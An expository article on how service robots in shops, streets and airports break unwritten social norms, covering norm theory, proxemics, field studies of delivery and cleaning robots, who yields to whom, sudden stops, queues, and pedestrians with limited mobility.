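# Social norm violations by service robots in public spaces

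## Norms in public places and what it means for a robot to break one

A service robot is a robot that does a job for or among people, such as guiding, selling, cleaning or delivering. In shops, stations and streets, it works among strangers, who follow many unwritten rules. A robot commits a social norm violation when it breaks one of these rules. For example, suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to a pharmacy on the upper floor of a shopping centre. It drives between two friends who are talking near the lift, then stops so close to the lift door that people coming out have to turn sideways. As the last of them squeezes past, it plays a welcome message. Even if the robot touches nobody and delivers the parcel on time, most people by the lift would say that it had behaved badly, though few could say exactly which rule it broke.

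### What a social norm is

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definition of social norms as "social attitudes of approval and disapproval" specifying how people should and should not act. It adds the older idea of a social script, the series of steps that people usually go through in a familiar situation. For instance, a customer who wants a drink stands right at the bar and looks at a member of staff. Under this definition, a robot breaks a norm when it departs from the script or gives the wrong signal, such as looking away from the person it is talking to.

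Sunstein's wording does not explain why people follow a norm when they would gain by breaking it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains this by what people expect of one another. In *The Rules We Live By*, she defines a rule R as a social norm for a type of situation S in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R applies in S and prefers to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow R in S. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough others think one ought to follow R. For some people, this second belief must include a possible penalty, even if only a scolding. People who lose either belief no longer prefer to follow the rule. A woman waits her turn at a ticket counter because the others are waiting and because she knows what they would think of her if she pushed in. If everybody pushed in,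 she would too. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. She calls walking on a particular side of a corridor a convention, because nobody gains from walking on the wrong side. Sunstein's looser definition covers both norms and conventions, as long as people disapprove of the breach. It suits the study of robots better, since bystanders may resent a robot that keeps to the wrong side as well as one that jumps a queue.

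A robot can break a norm in either sense without holding any beliefs, because the norm consists of what the people around it expect of one another. Whether they expect the same of a machine is a separate question, and harder to answer. The people by the lift may hold the delivery robot to the standards of a courteous stranger, to stricter ones because it has no personal reason to hurry, or to none, as they would a loose trolley. Finding out which requires observing them, since no definition can settle it.

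### Rules that nobody states

An implicit norm is a social norm that people follow without stating it and often notice only when someone breaks it. Bicchieri's examples include the rules against staring at a person one passes and against touching people one does not know well while talking to them. No code lists these norms, and newcomers to a country learn them by trial and error. If a norm forbids something, newcomers who watch the locals see that nobody does it, but cannot tell from that alone whether people disapprove of it or simply have no wish to do it. Locals may also struggle to explain the norms when asked. Bicchieri argues that people mostly comply automatically, on cues from the situation, and become aware of the beliefs behind their conduct only when something challenges them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares a system of norms to a grammar,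 which also marks what is acceptable and which nobody designed. Fluent speakers are often poor at explaining their own grammar, just as locals may be with their norms.

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied social norms by having people break them, in what sociologists call breaching experiments. In one, he had students behave like lodgers in their own families' homes and record what happened. Ordinary dealings became very difficult because parents and siblings could no longer make sense of the students' behavior. Most of the families were not amused, even after the students explained themselves. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* quotes one sister's reply: "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know." *Ethnomethodology* (vom Lehn, 2017) explains that the experiments were meant to uncover the "seen but unnoticed" features of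 familiar scenes. For example, none of the families had a stated rule against a son being excessively polite, but the norm became noticeable when he broke it.

A robot that drives between two friends breaks a norm accidentally, much as Garfinkel's students did deliberately, and some researchers use such breaches to study norms. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at an airport and used the robots' trouble getting around to study how much pedestrians ordinarily do for one another. Inferring norms from people's reactions requires some care, because a startled look shows that something was unexpected but not what it was, and a passer-by may also stare at a robot because they have never seen one before.

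### Glances and distances

The rule against staring is part of a larger pattern that the sociologist Erving Goffman named civil inattention, in which strangers acknowledge each other's presence but leave each other alone. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) describes two strangers approaching each other on a pavement. Each gives the other a quick, open glance at a proper distance, then both lower their eyes and look up again only as they pass. The glance must not suggest recognition, which would invite a conversation, or show distrust or hostility.

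Hirschauer is interested in how much work this takes. He chose lifts as his setting because they stretch a one-second encounter to about twenty seconds, during which strangers must keep showing that they have nothing to do with one another. They find a place to stand, hold their gaze still and pretend to be busy. A robot that turns its head to follow a passer-by fails at this because it is staring, even if its cameras need the view. A robot that greets everybody within range also fails, because it treats the brief look strangers use to decline conversation as an invitation to talk.

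Distance carries similar meanings. The anthropologist Edward Hall founded proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. He and the linguist George Trager began by listening for changes in Hall's voice. Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from various distances, and they measured the gap when both agreed that the voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four zones, each with a close and a far phase. Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* gives the figures in inches and feet.

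| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | touching, or nearly so | 6 to 18 inches (15 to 46 cm) | comforting, wrestling, love-making |
| Personal | 1.5 to 2.5 feet (46 to 76 cm) | 2.5 to 4 feet (76 cm to 1.2 m) | talk about personal matters |
| Social | 4 to 7 feet (1.2 to 2.1 m) | 7 to 12 feet (2.1 to 3.7 m) | impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | 12 to 25 feet (3.7 to 7.6 m) | 25 feet (7.6 m) or more | speeches, encounters with public figures |

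Hall thought the boundaries between distance zones lie where the senses change. Within eighteen inches, people begin to feel the warmth of another body and the face starts to blur. At about four feet, the other person moves out of reach. Social obligations also change with distance. Hall observed that a receptionist sitting less than ten feet from a visitor is more or less compelled to talk, while one sitting farther away can keep working. People do nearly all of this without being aware of it, which makes the zones a good example of implicit norms.

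Hall's own warnings limit how far robot designers can rely on his distances. His subjects were healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern seaboard of the United States, and many worked in business or the professions. He called the descriptions "only a first approximation" and denied that they represented even Americans in general. Noise and poor light bring people closer together. When a crowd presses underground passengers into the intimate zone, they remove the intimacy by keeping still, tensing their muscles and looking at nothing, so closeness alone does not decide whether anyone takes offence. The zones also describe encounters between people, and a robot has no breath and gives off little heat that people would take for body heat. Brown and colleagues' review of later work on robots reports that no single distance is right because preferences vary with the situation,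 the culture and the person, and that in a narrow passage a robot may acceptably come close on one side and not on the other.

### Norm violations, technical failures and unsettling looks

Giuliani and colleagues divide problems in interactions between people and robots into technical failures, such as dropping an object, and social norm violations, such as asking a pedestrian for directions, acknowledging the correct answer and then asking again. In the second example, the robot's speech and hearing may both have worked perfectly, but it took a step that does not belong at that point in the conversation.

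One event can, however, be both a malfunction and a norm violation, because whether a robot broke a norm depends on the expectations of the people around it, not on whether a part failed. In one of the experiments that Giuliani and colleagues analysed, a robot bartender's speech recognition failed to understand a customer, and the robot kept asking for his order. To the people at the bar, it was also conducting a conversation in a way no human bartender would. A second customer, who had been smiling and laughing at this, stopped as soon as the experimenter announced a system error, although the robot kept asking as before.

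The researchers who coded the videos ran into the same ambiguity. When a robot said it had not understood, one coder, who took an engineer's view, was likely to mark an error. The other could see good manners, since people often ask one another to repeat things. They agreed to judge every case from the participant's point of view. That rule also makes sense in public places, where hardly anyone can tell what is happening inside the robot. If a robot loses its network connection and stops in a doorway, the person with a suitcase behind it sees only that it is blocking the way.

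A robot can unsettle people who have no complaint about its conduct, for example because its face is nearly human or its head turns too smoothly. As a rough test, unease that remains when the robot is switched off comes from its looks, while a complaint that would apply equally to a plain box on wheels is about what the robot did. Looks do affect conduct indirectly, because they lead people to expect abilities. The designers of a robot that asked pedestrians in Munich for directions gave it arms without hands, because hands would have wrongly suggested that it could grasp things.

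### How researchers study robots in public

Much of what engineers know about robots moving among people comes from simulations and laboratories. In a laboratory study, experimenters can give people a task and change one thing at a time. Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, describe a study in which 105 participants, three at a time, walked between six stations while a robot moved among them. One of two algorithms or a remote human driver steered the robot, and the researchers could compare the three because the task stayed the same. In other tests, experimenters even tell people where to walk, which makes the robot's response easy to inspect but reveals little about what the people would have done unprompted.

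Laboratories give researchers more control, but their participants have agreed to meet a robot, have time for it, and tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. They may therefore forgive a robot that would anger a commuter. The evidence for this is indirect. Giuliani and colleagues found that participants laughed and smiled more when they could see an experimenter, but whether they could see one depended largely on the robot and task. An audience can also change how people behave even when they aren't trying to please it.

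A field study takes place where the robot would actually work, among people who did not come to take part in a study. Many are bystanders who happen to be near the robot and did not choose to use it. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that such encounters are often very brief and that researchers have little control over public places. This lack of control also leads to surprises. Gao and Huang suggest that no laboratory work had led anyone to expect young children to bully a robot by deliberately blocking its way. Researchers went on to study how a robot might recognise and avoid such bullying.

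Researchers study these encounters mainly through video. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of two cleaning robots with handheld cameras, watched all the footage, picked out forty incidents lasting between ten seconds and three minutes, and transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment. Video suits the study of norms because the meaning of an action often depends on the order of events. Stepping aside just before another person moves, for example, means something different from stepping aside a second after. The team chose clips that seemed noteworthy and did not try to count or classify everything that happened, so the clips show how awkward encounters unfold but not how often they occur. Consent was also difficult because many hundreds of people walked past, so the team relied on visible cameras, signs, permission from the airport authority and blurred faces.

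Interviews can reveal what people thought was happening, which video misses. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a study of a robot in city streets, used interviews to interpret reactions first seen on video. Most people walked past without noticing the robot. Interviews overrepresent the minority who stop, and from video alone it is hard to tell someone who never saw the robot from someone who saw it and politely looked away.

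Sometimes a hidden person drives the robot while bystanders believe it is acting by itself. Researchers use this method, called the Wizard of Oz technique, to try out conduct that no software can yet produce or to break a norm deliberately. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) lists a robot study of this kind among the modern descendants of Garfinkel's exercises. Such studies show how people respond to a behaviour, but not whether a robot would behave that way by itself, because the operator may be supplying social sense that the software lacks.

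Field researchers can also compare conditions, but with less confidence than in a laboratory. The street study added an animated flag pole to its robot and found that passers-by did not give the robot significantly more attention. On a street, however, the weather and the crowd also change between conditions, for example from morning to noon. Longer trials reduce this problem. Gao and Huang cite a team that tested its navigation method in a crowded cafeteria over three months and collected 488 runs, enough that one unusual lunchtime would have little effect on the results.

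## How close robots pass and who gives way

In most encounters between a service robot and the public, the two pass each other within a few seconds, usually without anyone speaking. The sociologists Ryave and Schenkein used the term "the navigational problem" for how pedestrians in a busy street get from one place to another without bumping into each other. People solve it jointly by watching one another and each making small corrections. When a robot makes these corrections badly, the people around it have to make more of them.

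### A pass, step by step

A pass has five steps, which overlap in practice. Each party notices the other, predicts where the other is heading, chooses a side, adjusts its speed or path, and goes by. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) examined these steps in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* by following food delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and filming them with two cameras. The robots are six-wheeled boxes that are about knee height and weigh about 35 kg.

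For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. In the busier district, commuters walked fast, faced forward and often talked on the phone. Very few looked down at the robots, which were about 72 cm tall, so near-collisions and last-moment swerves were frequent. In the quieter district, people strolled, and some stopped to watch.

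Once people have noticed a robot, they have to guess what it will do next. In one of the English clips, a pedestrian with a shopping bag kept a steady distance behind a robot for about twelve seconds. The robot then slowed, drifted left and back, and braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped mid-step with one arm out for balance and started round the left side, but the robot set off again and the pedestrian had to overtake on the right. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) discuss this near-trip in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* and point out that nothing visible in the street explained the stop. A pedestrian who stops suddenly has usually dropped or remembered something, and the people behind can often guess which, but the robot gave no such clues.

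Uncertainty about what a robot will do can matter more than the path it takes. Chan and Hauser (2023) interviewed 21 university students who had walked down a simulated hallway towards Spot, a four-legged robot. Nobody had told them that it was programmed to go round them, and one wondered whether it might jump. Participants who had been scared or wary relaxed when they realised that it would avoid them. The participants were volunteers, and many were curious about robots.

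To choose which side to pass on, a robot has to recognise which people are together. Ryave and Schenkein observed that a person walking alone is expected to go round people who are walking together. One robot in Reeves and colleagues' footage drove straight at three companions on a wide pavement. They spread out around it and then closed up again, while the robot braked and then continued. On a narrower pavement, a pair moved into single file and squeezed along the kerb between a metal post and the road. In both cases the robot reacted to something in front of it, but its driving did not take into account that the people were together.

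Another clip shows a robot moving to the side of the pavement that a pedestrian had already chosen. The pedestrian, who was pushing a buggy, saw the robot coming and moved towards the shop fronts, leaving the middle of the pavement free. The robot steered round a bin and some rubbish bags, then kept going towards the shop fronts. The pedestrian pulled the buggy in tighter, had to stop, and blew out their cheeks in exasperation as the robot drove on. The robot hit neither the bin nor the buggy, but Reeves and colleagues argue that where space is tight, people on an English street would normally let the person with the buggy go first.

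Robots also have to adjust early enough for the other person to respond. On a wide path, a robot and a pedestrian were heading straight for each other, and the robot braked only at close range. It turned aside only after the pedestrian had swung round it, almost touching it. Late braking can also mislead a third person. At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked for one pedestrian, and another pedestrian, who had paused for the robot, took this as an offer to go first. The robot started moving again shortly after that person stepped out. This is one form of the halting problem, the confusion when a robot stops and people can't tell whether it is yielding or stuck.

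People who are given room to pass usually hurry through it. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who saw a robot approaching, stopped work and cleared a gap. The robot seemed to slow down in the gap. The cleaner said "come on, then", followed by "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. After the wait, the kick looks more like a complaint about an unacknowledged favour than the abuse it might seem out of context.

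### Why no single distance is right

Studies don't give designers a single distance that a robot could keep from everybody to avoid much of this, because they measure different things. Some record how far away pedestrians are when they start to turn aside, and others record how close the pedestrian and the robot come. A pedestrian who starts to turn aside at five metres may still brush past the robot.

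Researchers recorded the first kind over two days in August 2023, in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany. They filmed pedestrians walking past two cleaning robots, one just under a metre tall and the other a sweeper about one and a half metres tall. Each robot drove in circles for part of the time and in a series of offset rectangles for the rest, a route with more and tighter turns. They then coded the behaviour of 498 people from two hours of video, half an hour for each pairing of robot and route.

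| | People observed | Changed their path sideways | Began doing so within 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cleaning robot | 276 | 48% | 9 people |
| Larger sweeping robot | 222 | 64% | 4 people |
| Circular route | 247 | 48% | 4 people |
| Offset rectangular route | 251 | 61% | 9 people |
| Not looking at a phone | 460 | 55% | 11 people |
| Looking at a phone | 38 | 50% | 2 people |

The larger robot and the rectangular route both made people step aside significantly more often. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger robot, a sweeper, also had visible brushes, made a different noise and left people less room in the passage to walk straight on. The rectangular route also covered more of the floor, and its turns may have been harder to anticipate.

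Nearly everyone who changed path started while still more than 1.2 metres from the robot, about the outer limit of Hall's personal zone. The larger robot did not significantly change that distance. The rectangular route was associated with more late starts, but only thirteen people in the whole sample started late, so coding a few people differently could change the result.

Phone use made no significant difference to how often people stepped aside or how close they were to the robot when they began. However, 29% of phone users never looked at the robot, compared with 8% of everyone else. Those who never looked still got round it, perhaps because they heard it or saw it at the edge of their vision. There are good reasons to be cautious about basing a safety case on these results. There were only 38 phone users, and some may have put the phone away before they came near. When a second person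 coded 12% of the data, the two coders' agreement about who was distracted was only slightly better than chance. The researchers also excluded anyone who turned off into a side exit, which could include people avoiding the robot.

The same smaller model of robot had earlier worked in a busy German train station. *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2022) examined how passers-by there reacted to the robot and came into conflict with it, using observation, interviews and a questionnaire. Most people noticed the robot, and about a third ignored it. Conflicts over space were mostly quiet, with about one person in four slowing down, speeding up or changing course to avoid it. According to Chan and Hauser, people's stated worries included collisions between the robot and pedestrians, and the loss of jobs.

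One in four is less than half the rate in the Ulm passage, where people had more room to walk round a robot. The researchers there also counted any visible sideways change, so someone who drifted slightly to the left without seeming interested would count as avoiding the robot in Ulm but might count as ignoring it at the station. Such differences make it risky to use a distance or an avoidance rate from one study in another robot's software.

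Approach angle, crowding and speed also matter. *Perceived Appropriateness*, a Delft doctoral thesis (Zhou, 2025), reports more than thirty hours of observation at a former navy base in Amsterdam that is now open to the public. An operator, trying not to be recognised as one, drove a low, 50 kg robot at one metre per second, a slow walking pace. Observers recorded 427 conflicts, situations in which the robot and a person would have collided if neither had given way. They rated how late each person gave way from 1 (very early) to 7 (at the very last minute).

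People who gave way later came closer to the robot. Lateness averaged 4.29 among those who came within Hall's intimate zone and 1.58 among those who stayed in the public zone. People also gave way slightly later when the area was busy (3.60) than at average times (3.17). Nearly everyone who met the robot head-on or overtook it changed direction, whereas people whose path crossed the robot's were more likely to change speed. A robot that detects only sidesteps would therefore miss many of the people who make room for it when their paths cross. Cyclists kept further away than walkers.

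Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, watched delivery robots in West Hollywood, California, and found that pedestrians reacted more strongly to robots that were fast, close or head-on. People moved aside by an average of two metres on pavements less than two metres wide, compared with one metre on pavements more than four metres wide. If those figures are right, many people on the narrow pavements must have stepped off them, and Marohn did see pedestrians step into the street. But the estimates may be rough, and with 25 observations in all, each comparison rests on a few people.

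The right distance also depends on what the robot is trying to do. In a review of earlier work in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) note that persuasive messages between people worked worst at less than 0.6 metres and best at 1.2 to 1.5 metres. Yet a humanoid robot that came as close as 0.6 metres got more compliance than one that stayed outside people's personal space. Compliance doesn't show that people were comfortable, since someone may well do as a robot asks to make it go away.

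These studies took place in several countries, but they also used different robots, streets and methods of counting, so comparing their distances would not isolate the effect of culture. Even the two districts within Seoul differed markedly. Cheon and Shin also saw people there keep their distance from one another while freely touching the robots, fiddling with their antennas and opening the lids of their food compartments. The distance people keep from strangers in a place may therefore not reliably indicate the distance they will keep from a robot.

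### Who gives way

In both Seoul districts, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved to avoid anyone. The robots sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Cheon and Shin, who followed the robots for whole working days, noticed that the robots did this only when a person was in the way, and not for banners, boxes, dogs or other delivery robots. That makes sense if the signal is meant to make the obstacle move, since a banner can't, but it also means that the robots treat pedestrians as the only obstacles that can be told to move.

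People's reactions to the robot changed with the time of day. Office workers called it a nuisance on their way to lunch, and some of them patted it on the way back. At the busiest times it kept stopping and honking, and people who saw how slowly it moved wondered aloud how the food would survive the trip.

The English footage shows similar concessions, some by people at work. A man delivering food to a restaurant was setting out traffic cones around an open basement door when a robot arrived. He pulled his trolley in, pulled it in again as the robot turned, waited for it to pass, and went back to his cones. Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work. In their view, the street "grants passage" to the robots, whose apparent autonomy depends partly on the labour of people who are neither customers nor staff of the robot company. They add that accommodation does not imply acceptance.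 Someone who moves a trolley may just want to avoid an accident.

These studies are much better evidence of how people give way than of how often they do. Cheon and Shin offer partial findings to illustrate a research method, and the two English papers draw on the same three days of filming, from which the researchers picked clips that showed clear encounters. But Zhou did count conflicts in Amsterdam, and pedestrians gave way in 414 of 427 (97%).

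However, the operator had instructions never to give way. The robot held its line and stopped only when someone was within 50 cm of its front, so anyone who did not want to end up face to face with it had to move. The 97% therefore does not measure what people would do if the robot were also willing to give way. It does show that a robot can drive through a public place as if nobody were there and almost never stop, because other people will prevent the collisions. A company that counted only collisions and completed deliveries could easily mistake this for good navigation.

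The researchers held 32 interviews with 60 pedestrians who had just encountered the robot. Most described the encounter in friendly terms, with words such as "strange", "interesting" and "nice". They became more critical when asked whether the robot should change its behaviour. In eleven interviews somebody clearly wanted it to adapt, in seven nobody did, and the rest fell in between. People who had met it on a narrow street were more likely to want a change. Later in the thesis, Zhou asked how a robot should correct itself after behaving badly in a narrow space. People strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong.

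In Amsterdam, pedestrians on their own gave way earlier than pairs, and pairs earlier than larger groups. People who were standing still were the least willing to give way. They accounted for only 14 of the conflicts but 5 of the 13 emergency stops. They may not have noticed the robot, particularly if they were facing each other in conversation. They may also have felt that the robot should go round them, as most people would expect a stranger to do.

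### People who cannot easily step aside

The pair who balanced along the kerb were physically able to do so, as was a pedestrian in another English clip who twisted sideways and lifted a bag to fit between a robot and a lamp post. A person in a wheelchair cannot turn sideways to fit through a gap, and may be unable to get down a kerb that a walker steps off without thinking. For someone with a white cane, a robot that stops without warning is another obstacle in a place that was clear the day before.

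In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. In an essay for CityLab that November, she wrote that the lights changed while she was still in the road, and she had to force her chair up over the kerb beside the ramp. The university paused its trial of the robots. The robot blocked her because of where it had stopped, though most pedestrians could easily have walked around it. There was no collision, and a record of the robot's movements would have shown it standing still, which is normally the safest thing for a robot to do.

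The field studies include few people in this position. Zhou acknowledges seeing few vulnerable pedestrians, and Reeves and colleagues point out that neither of their fieldworkers has a physical, visual or hearing impairment, which shaped what they noticed. People with less severe constraints provide some hints. In Amsterdam, seven people with pushchairs left the robot less room than other pedestrians did and looked at it for longer, which the observers took as a sign that they expected the robot to move. People who looked older gave way later than younger people on narrow pavements, but earlier on wide ones. Zhou suggests that some had reduced mobility and expected the robot to accommodate them. That would fit the pattern, but the observers were guessing ages and nobody tested the explanation.

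Three times the robot met someone carrying large boxes, and each time the operator realised afterwards that they had steered out of the way, against their own instructions. The operators were researchers who had trained themselves to ignore pedestrians, but they apparently still made room out of habit for people with full arms, though three cases are weak evidence.

### Defer, insist or copy

The simplest policy would be for robots always to give way. Pedestrians did not ask for the robot, most of them do not benefit from its errand, and waiting does not inconvenience a robot. The people interviewed in Amsterdam tended to favor this policy, at least where space was limited.

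In a crowd, though, a robot that always waits may never get through, and it is in the way while it waits. Ackerman's robot was in the way without pushing past anybody. Some people also enjoy testing a machine that backs down. In Amsterdam, nine encounters involved somebody deliberately blocking the robot's path. Three ended in an emergency stop, but in five the person gave way late, and the observers had the impression that people gave up because the robot did not respond at all. This is only suggestive, since there were so few cases and no comparison with a robot that did respond, but it counts against the idea that politeness alone will protect a robot from teasing.

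Babel and colleagues argue that a service robot sometimes needs to be assertive, meaning that it pursues its task confidently and without threats. Human cleaners, for example, can ask people to step aside without seeming rude. The team tested fifteen conflict resolution strategies from psychology in two online experiments, one set in a train station (61 participants) and the other in a home (93 participants). In both, the robot had to clean a spot where a person had put some belongings, and participants judged how acceptable each strategy was and whether they would comply. For comparison, a human cleaner used the same strategies.

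Some strategies appealed to reason, such as explaining the robot's goal or pointing out how the person would benefit. Others relied on humour, sympathy or thanks. The negative ones included annoying the person until they moved, commanding them and threatening them. Positive and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Threats and commands frightened some participants or provoked reactance, the urge to resist attempts to limit one's freedom. A few strategies, such as moving closer or appealing to empathy, worked only for a robot or only for a human, or were acceptable in only one of the two settings.

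So a robot that has to ask should explain itself and avoid giving orders. The Seoul robots' spoken message, which includes a reason, therefore looks better than their horn, although Cheon and Shin did not compare the two. Participants in the experiments were at home with a screen, so the results don't show how people would respond when they were late for a train or had a heavy suitcase to move. When an earlier team had a small robot claim the right of way at a door by movement alone, people gave way only about half the time, and some said they would have preferred the robot to speak.

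In the station experiment, politeness and trust predicted whether people found a strategy acceptable, but interpersonal power predicted whether they complied. If a robot can get people to move without their finding its approach acceptable, a high rate of compliance doesn't show that the robot behaved well. Even a courteous request assumes that the listener is able to comply. Playing "Let me pass by" is reasonable when the listener is an office worker with a coffee, but insulting when it is someone whose wheelchair is wedged between a wall and a parked scooter.

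A third proposal is that the robot should do whatever people in that place already do, which avoids a choice between deference and assertion. It would go round groups, let the buggy through and hurry when somebody made room for it. This would have prevented most of the English incidents. It would also let a robot take its turn in a crowd, because pedestrians do not always defer to one another.

It is hard to decide what counts as the existing norm. In Seoul and Amsterdam, people regularly stepped aside for robots, which could satisfy the first of Bicchieri's conditions, that others follow the rule. It is much less certain whether people also think they ought to step aside. The pedestrian with the buggy gave way and showed exasperation in the same few seconds. A robot trained on records of who moves for whom, as some learned navigation systems might be, could treat it as a norm that people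 make way for robots, when the records only showed people avoiding a collision. It might also learn that lone walkers give way sooner than groups, and start yielding less to people who are alone.

Some norms are objectionable even when a robot reads them correctly. *What's appropriate?!*, an essay on robots in public spaces, asks whether robots should conform to existing norms that are oppressive or discriminatory. Suppose people on some street habitually make room for men in suits but expect street vendors to get out of the way. A robot that copied this habit would fit in, but it would slight vendors many times a day, even though the company behind it never decided to slight anyone. If the company doesn't want the robot to copy such habits, someone there has to decide which local customs are unjust, and residents may disagree.

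Treating everyone identically does not solve the problem either, because stepping aside is much harder for some people than for others. Zhou proposes that a robot should consider whether a person is aware of it and how much effort giving way would take them. It would wait for someone with a pushchair and go round people who are standing still, but it could still ask a group blocking the whole pavement to let it through. This seems to me the most defensible of the proposals, and it fits how the Amsterdam operators behaved when they steered round the people with boxes. It depends, however, on what the robot can recognise. Zhou expects many of the relevant signs to be hard to detect reliably and suggests starting with easier ones, such as a phone in the hand, a pushchair or a large object being carried.

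## Sudden stops, queues and doorways

A robot that stops for someone can cause more trouble than it did while moving. The most detailed evidence comes from a large European airport, where Brown and colleagues filmed two commercial cleaning robots, a chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60 and a hip-high Ecobot 40. The robots cleaned autonomously during opening hours in a long hallway, a transfer hall and a rotunda by the gates. Human cleaners worked alongside them, sweeping under benches and sometimes going over floor that a robot had already covered. The researchers also interviewed the head of the cleaning unit and two of the staff who looked after the robots.

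The forty episodes the team picked from its six hours of video include smooth and typical encounters as well as awkward ones, so forty is not a count of norm violations. The researchers say the robots moved without trouble much of the time. People stare at the robot in several clips, and some of the staring may be due to the two people walking behind it with cameras.

### Stopping without yielding

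In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall, near each other but not together, when a robot came across their path. It stopped directly in front of them, though it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived if it had kept going. Both groups broke their stride and waited a few seconds, but the robot showed no sign of moving. The couple then went round one side and the mother and child round the other. A moment later the robot set off into the mother and child's new path and turned slightly towards them. The mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

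A pedestrian who stops in front of others and waits is usually letting them go first, and they expect that person to stay put until they have passed. Brown and colleagues point out that a sidestep avoids a collision and also signals to everyone nearby that they should adjust in turn. A person would have taken the mother's change of direction as a cue to wait another second or move off the other way.

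Current robots typically stop when they detect an obstacle inside a safety bubble around them (Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, 2025, *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*). The airport study does not describe the robots' software, but a rule like this could produce the whole episode. The robot would stop when people entered the bubble and start again when they moved aside. Both actions follow the rule, which does not account for who is waiting for whom. In crowds, a robot may also freeze because its software cannot find a path that keeps the required distance from everyone.

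Brown and two co-authors had already described this pattern in self-driving cars and named it the halting problem. After the car stops, it and other road users may start moving at the same moment and then all stop again, sometimes several times. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises the study, which drew on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one video, a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street. As the car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family stepped into the road, the car moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

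The family had turned down the car's apparent offer, waited, and then accepted it, and the car did not respond to any of this. Car enthusiasts shot the footage and chose what to upload, so, like the airport clips, it is a poor basis for estimating how often cars do this. Brown says the companies treat their cars' performance on the road as a trade secret.

Human drivers settle most such cases by the way they move. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that movement lets them make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. The article, first published in The Conversation, also describes self-driving cars' tendency to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they meet a perceived problem. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), an update on Brown's project, still lists reading intentions from speed as difficult for computers.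 Some stops also last far too long to look like courtesy. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman behind two motionless robotaxis sat through ten green lights before she called 911.

One remedy is to have the robot signal what its stop means. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, designed and evaluated cues for a robot that meets a pedestrian at a doorway or bottleneck, because people meet these robots without knowing how they behave. A robot can also signal by where it stands. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot at a lift should stand where a waiting person would, so that others can see it is waiting. But a signal helps only if the robot does what it signals. A light meaning "after you" would have made things worse for the mother and child if the robot had still set off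 when it did.

### Queues and luggage

At an airport café, three people were queuing at the counter. A robot turned and headed for the small gap between the man at the front and the woman behind him. He stepped forward and the two women stepped back, which opened a lane. The robot stopped and wiggled left and right while all three stared. After a second or two, the woman in the middle widened the gap further. The robot's steering wheel spun all the way to the right, then all the way to the left. The robot then turned and went round the far side of the queue, where the last woman had to get out of its way.

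People are expected not to cut through a queue without good reason. Where people stand shows who is next and where newcomers should join. A passer-by can recognise a queue from the line of people in front of a counter, and can see that a gap in it leads only to the counter. A human cleaner would come back later to clean there. A cleaning robot that only avoids collisions treats three people in a queue as separate obstacles and the floor between them as space to clean.

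Queues are harder for a robot to recognise than the groups of companions that pedestrians walk round, because people in a queue may be strangers, and software that looks for people walking together at the same pace could miss them. Roboticists have worked on the problem since at least 2002, when Nakauchi and Simmons published *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*. Brown and colleagues cite that paper for the point that recognising a queue means modelling both which way people face and how far apart they stand. The café clip is therefore poor evidence of what robots in general can do. It shows what two commercial floor cleaners did, and the researchers say it would be unfair to judge these machines on social skills that nobody designed them to have.

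The longest disruption took place outside a toilet. Eight people were going in or waiting, and a robot was moving back and forth about a metre from the doors. One man stood with his luggage, waiting for his companion. The floor by the doors was empty for a few seconds, and the robot cleaned a bit of it. Then it went back and forth among the people waiting, who had to keep making room. When the man's companion came out, the robot drove up to the pair and began to drive between them and their bags. They grabbed the bags and stepped back. The robot finally stopped in front of the toilet door, and people squeezed past it to get in and out.

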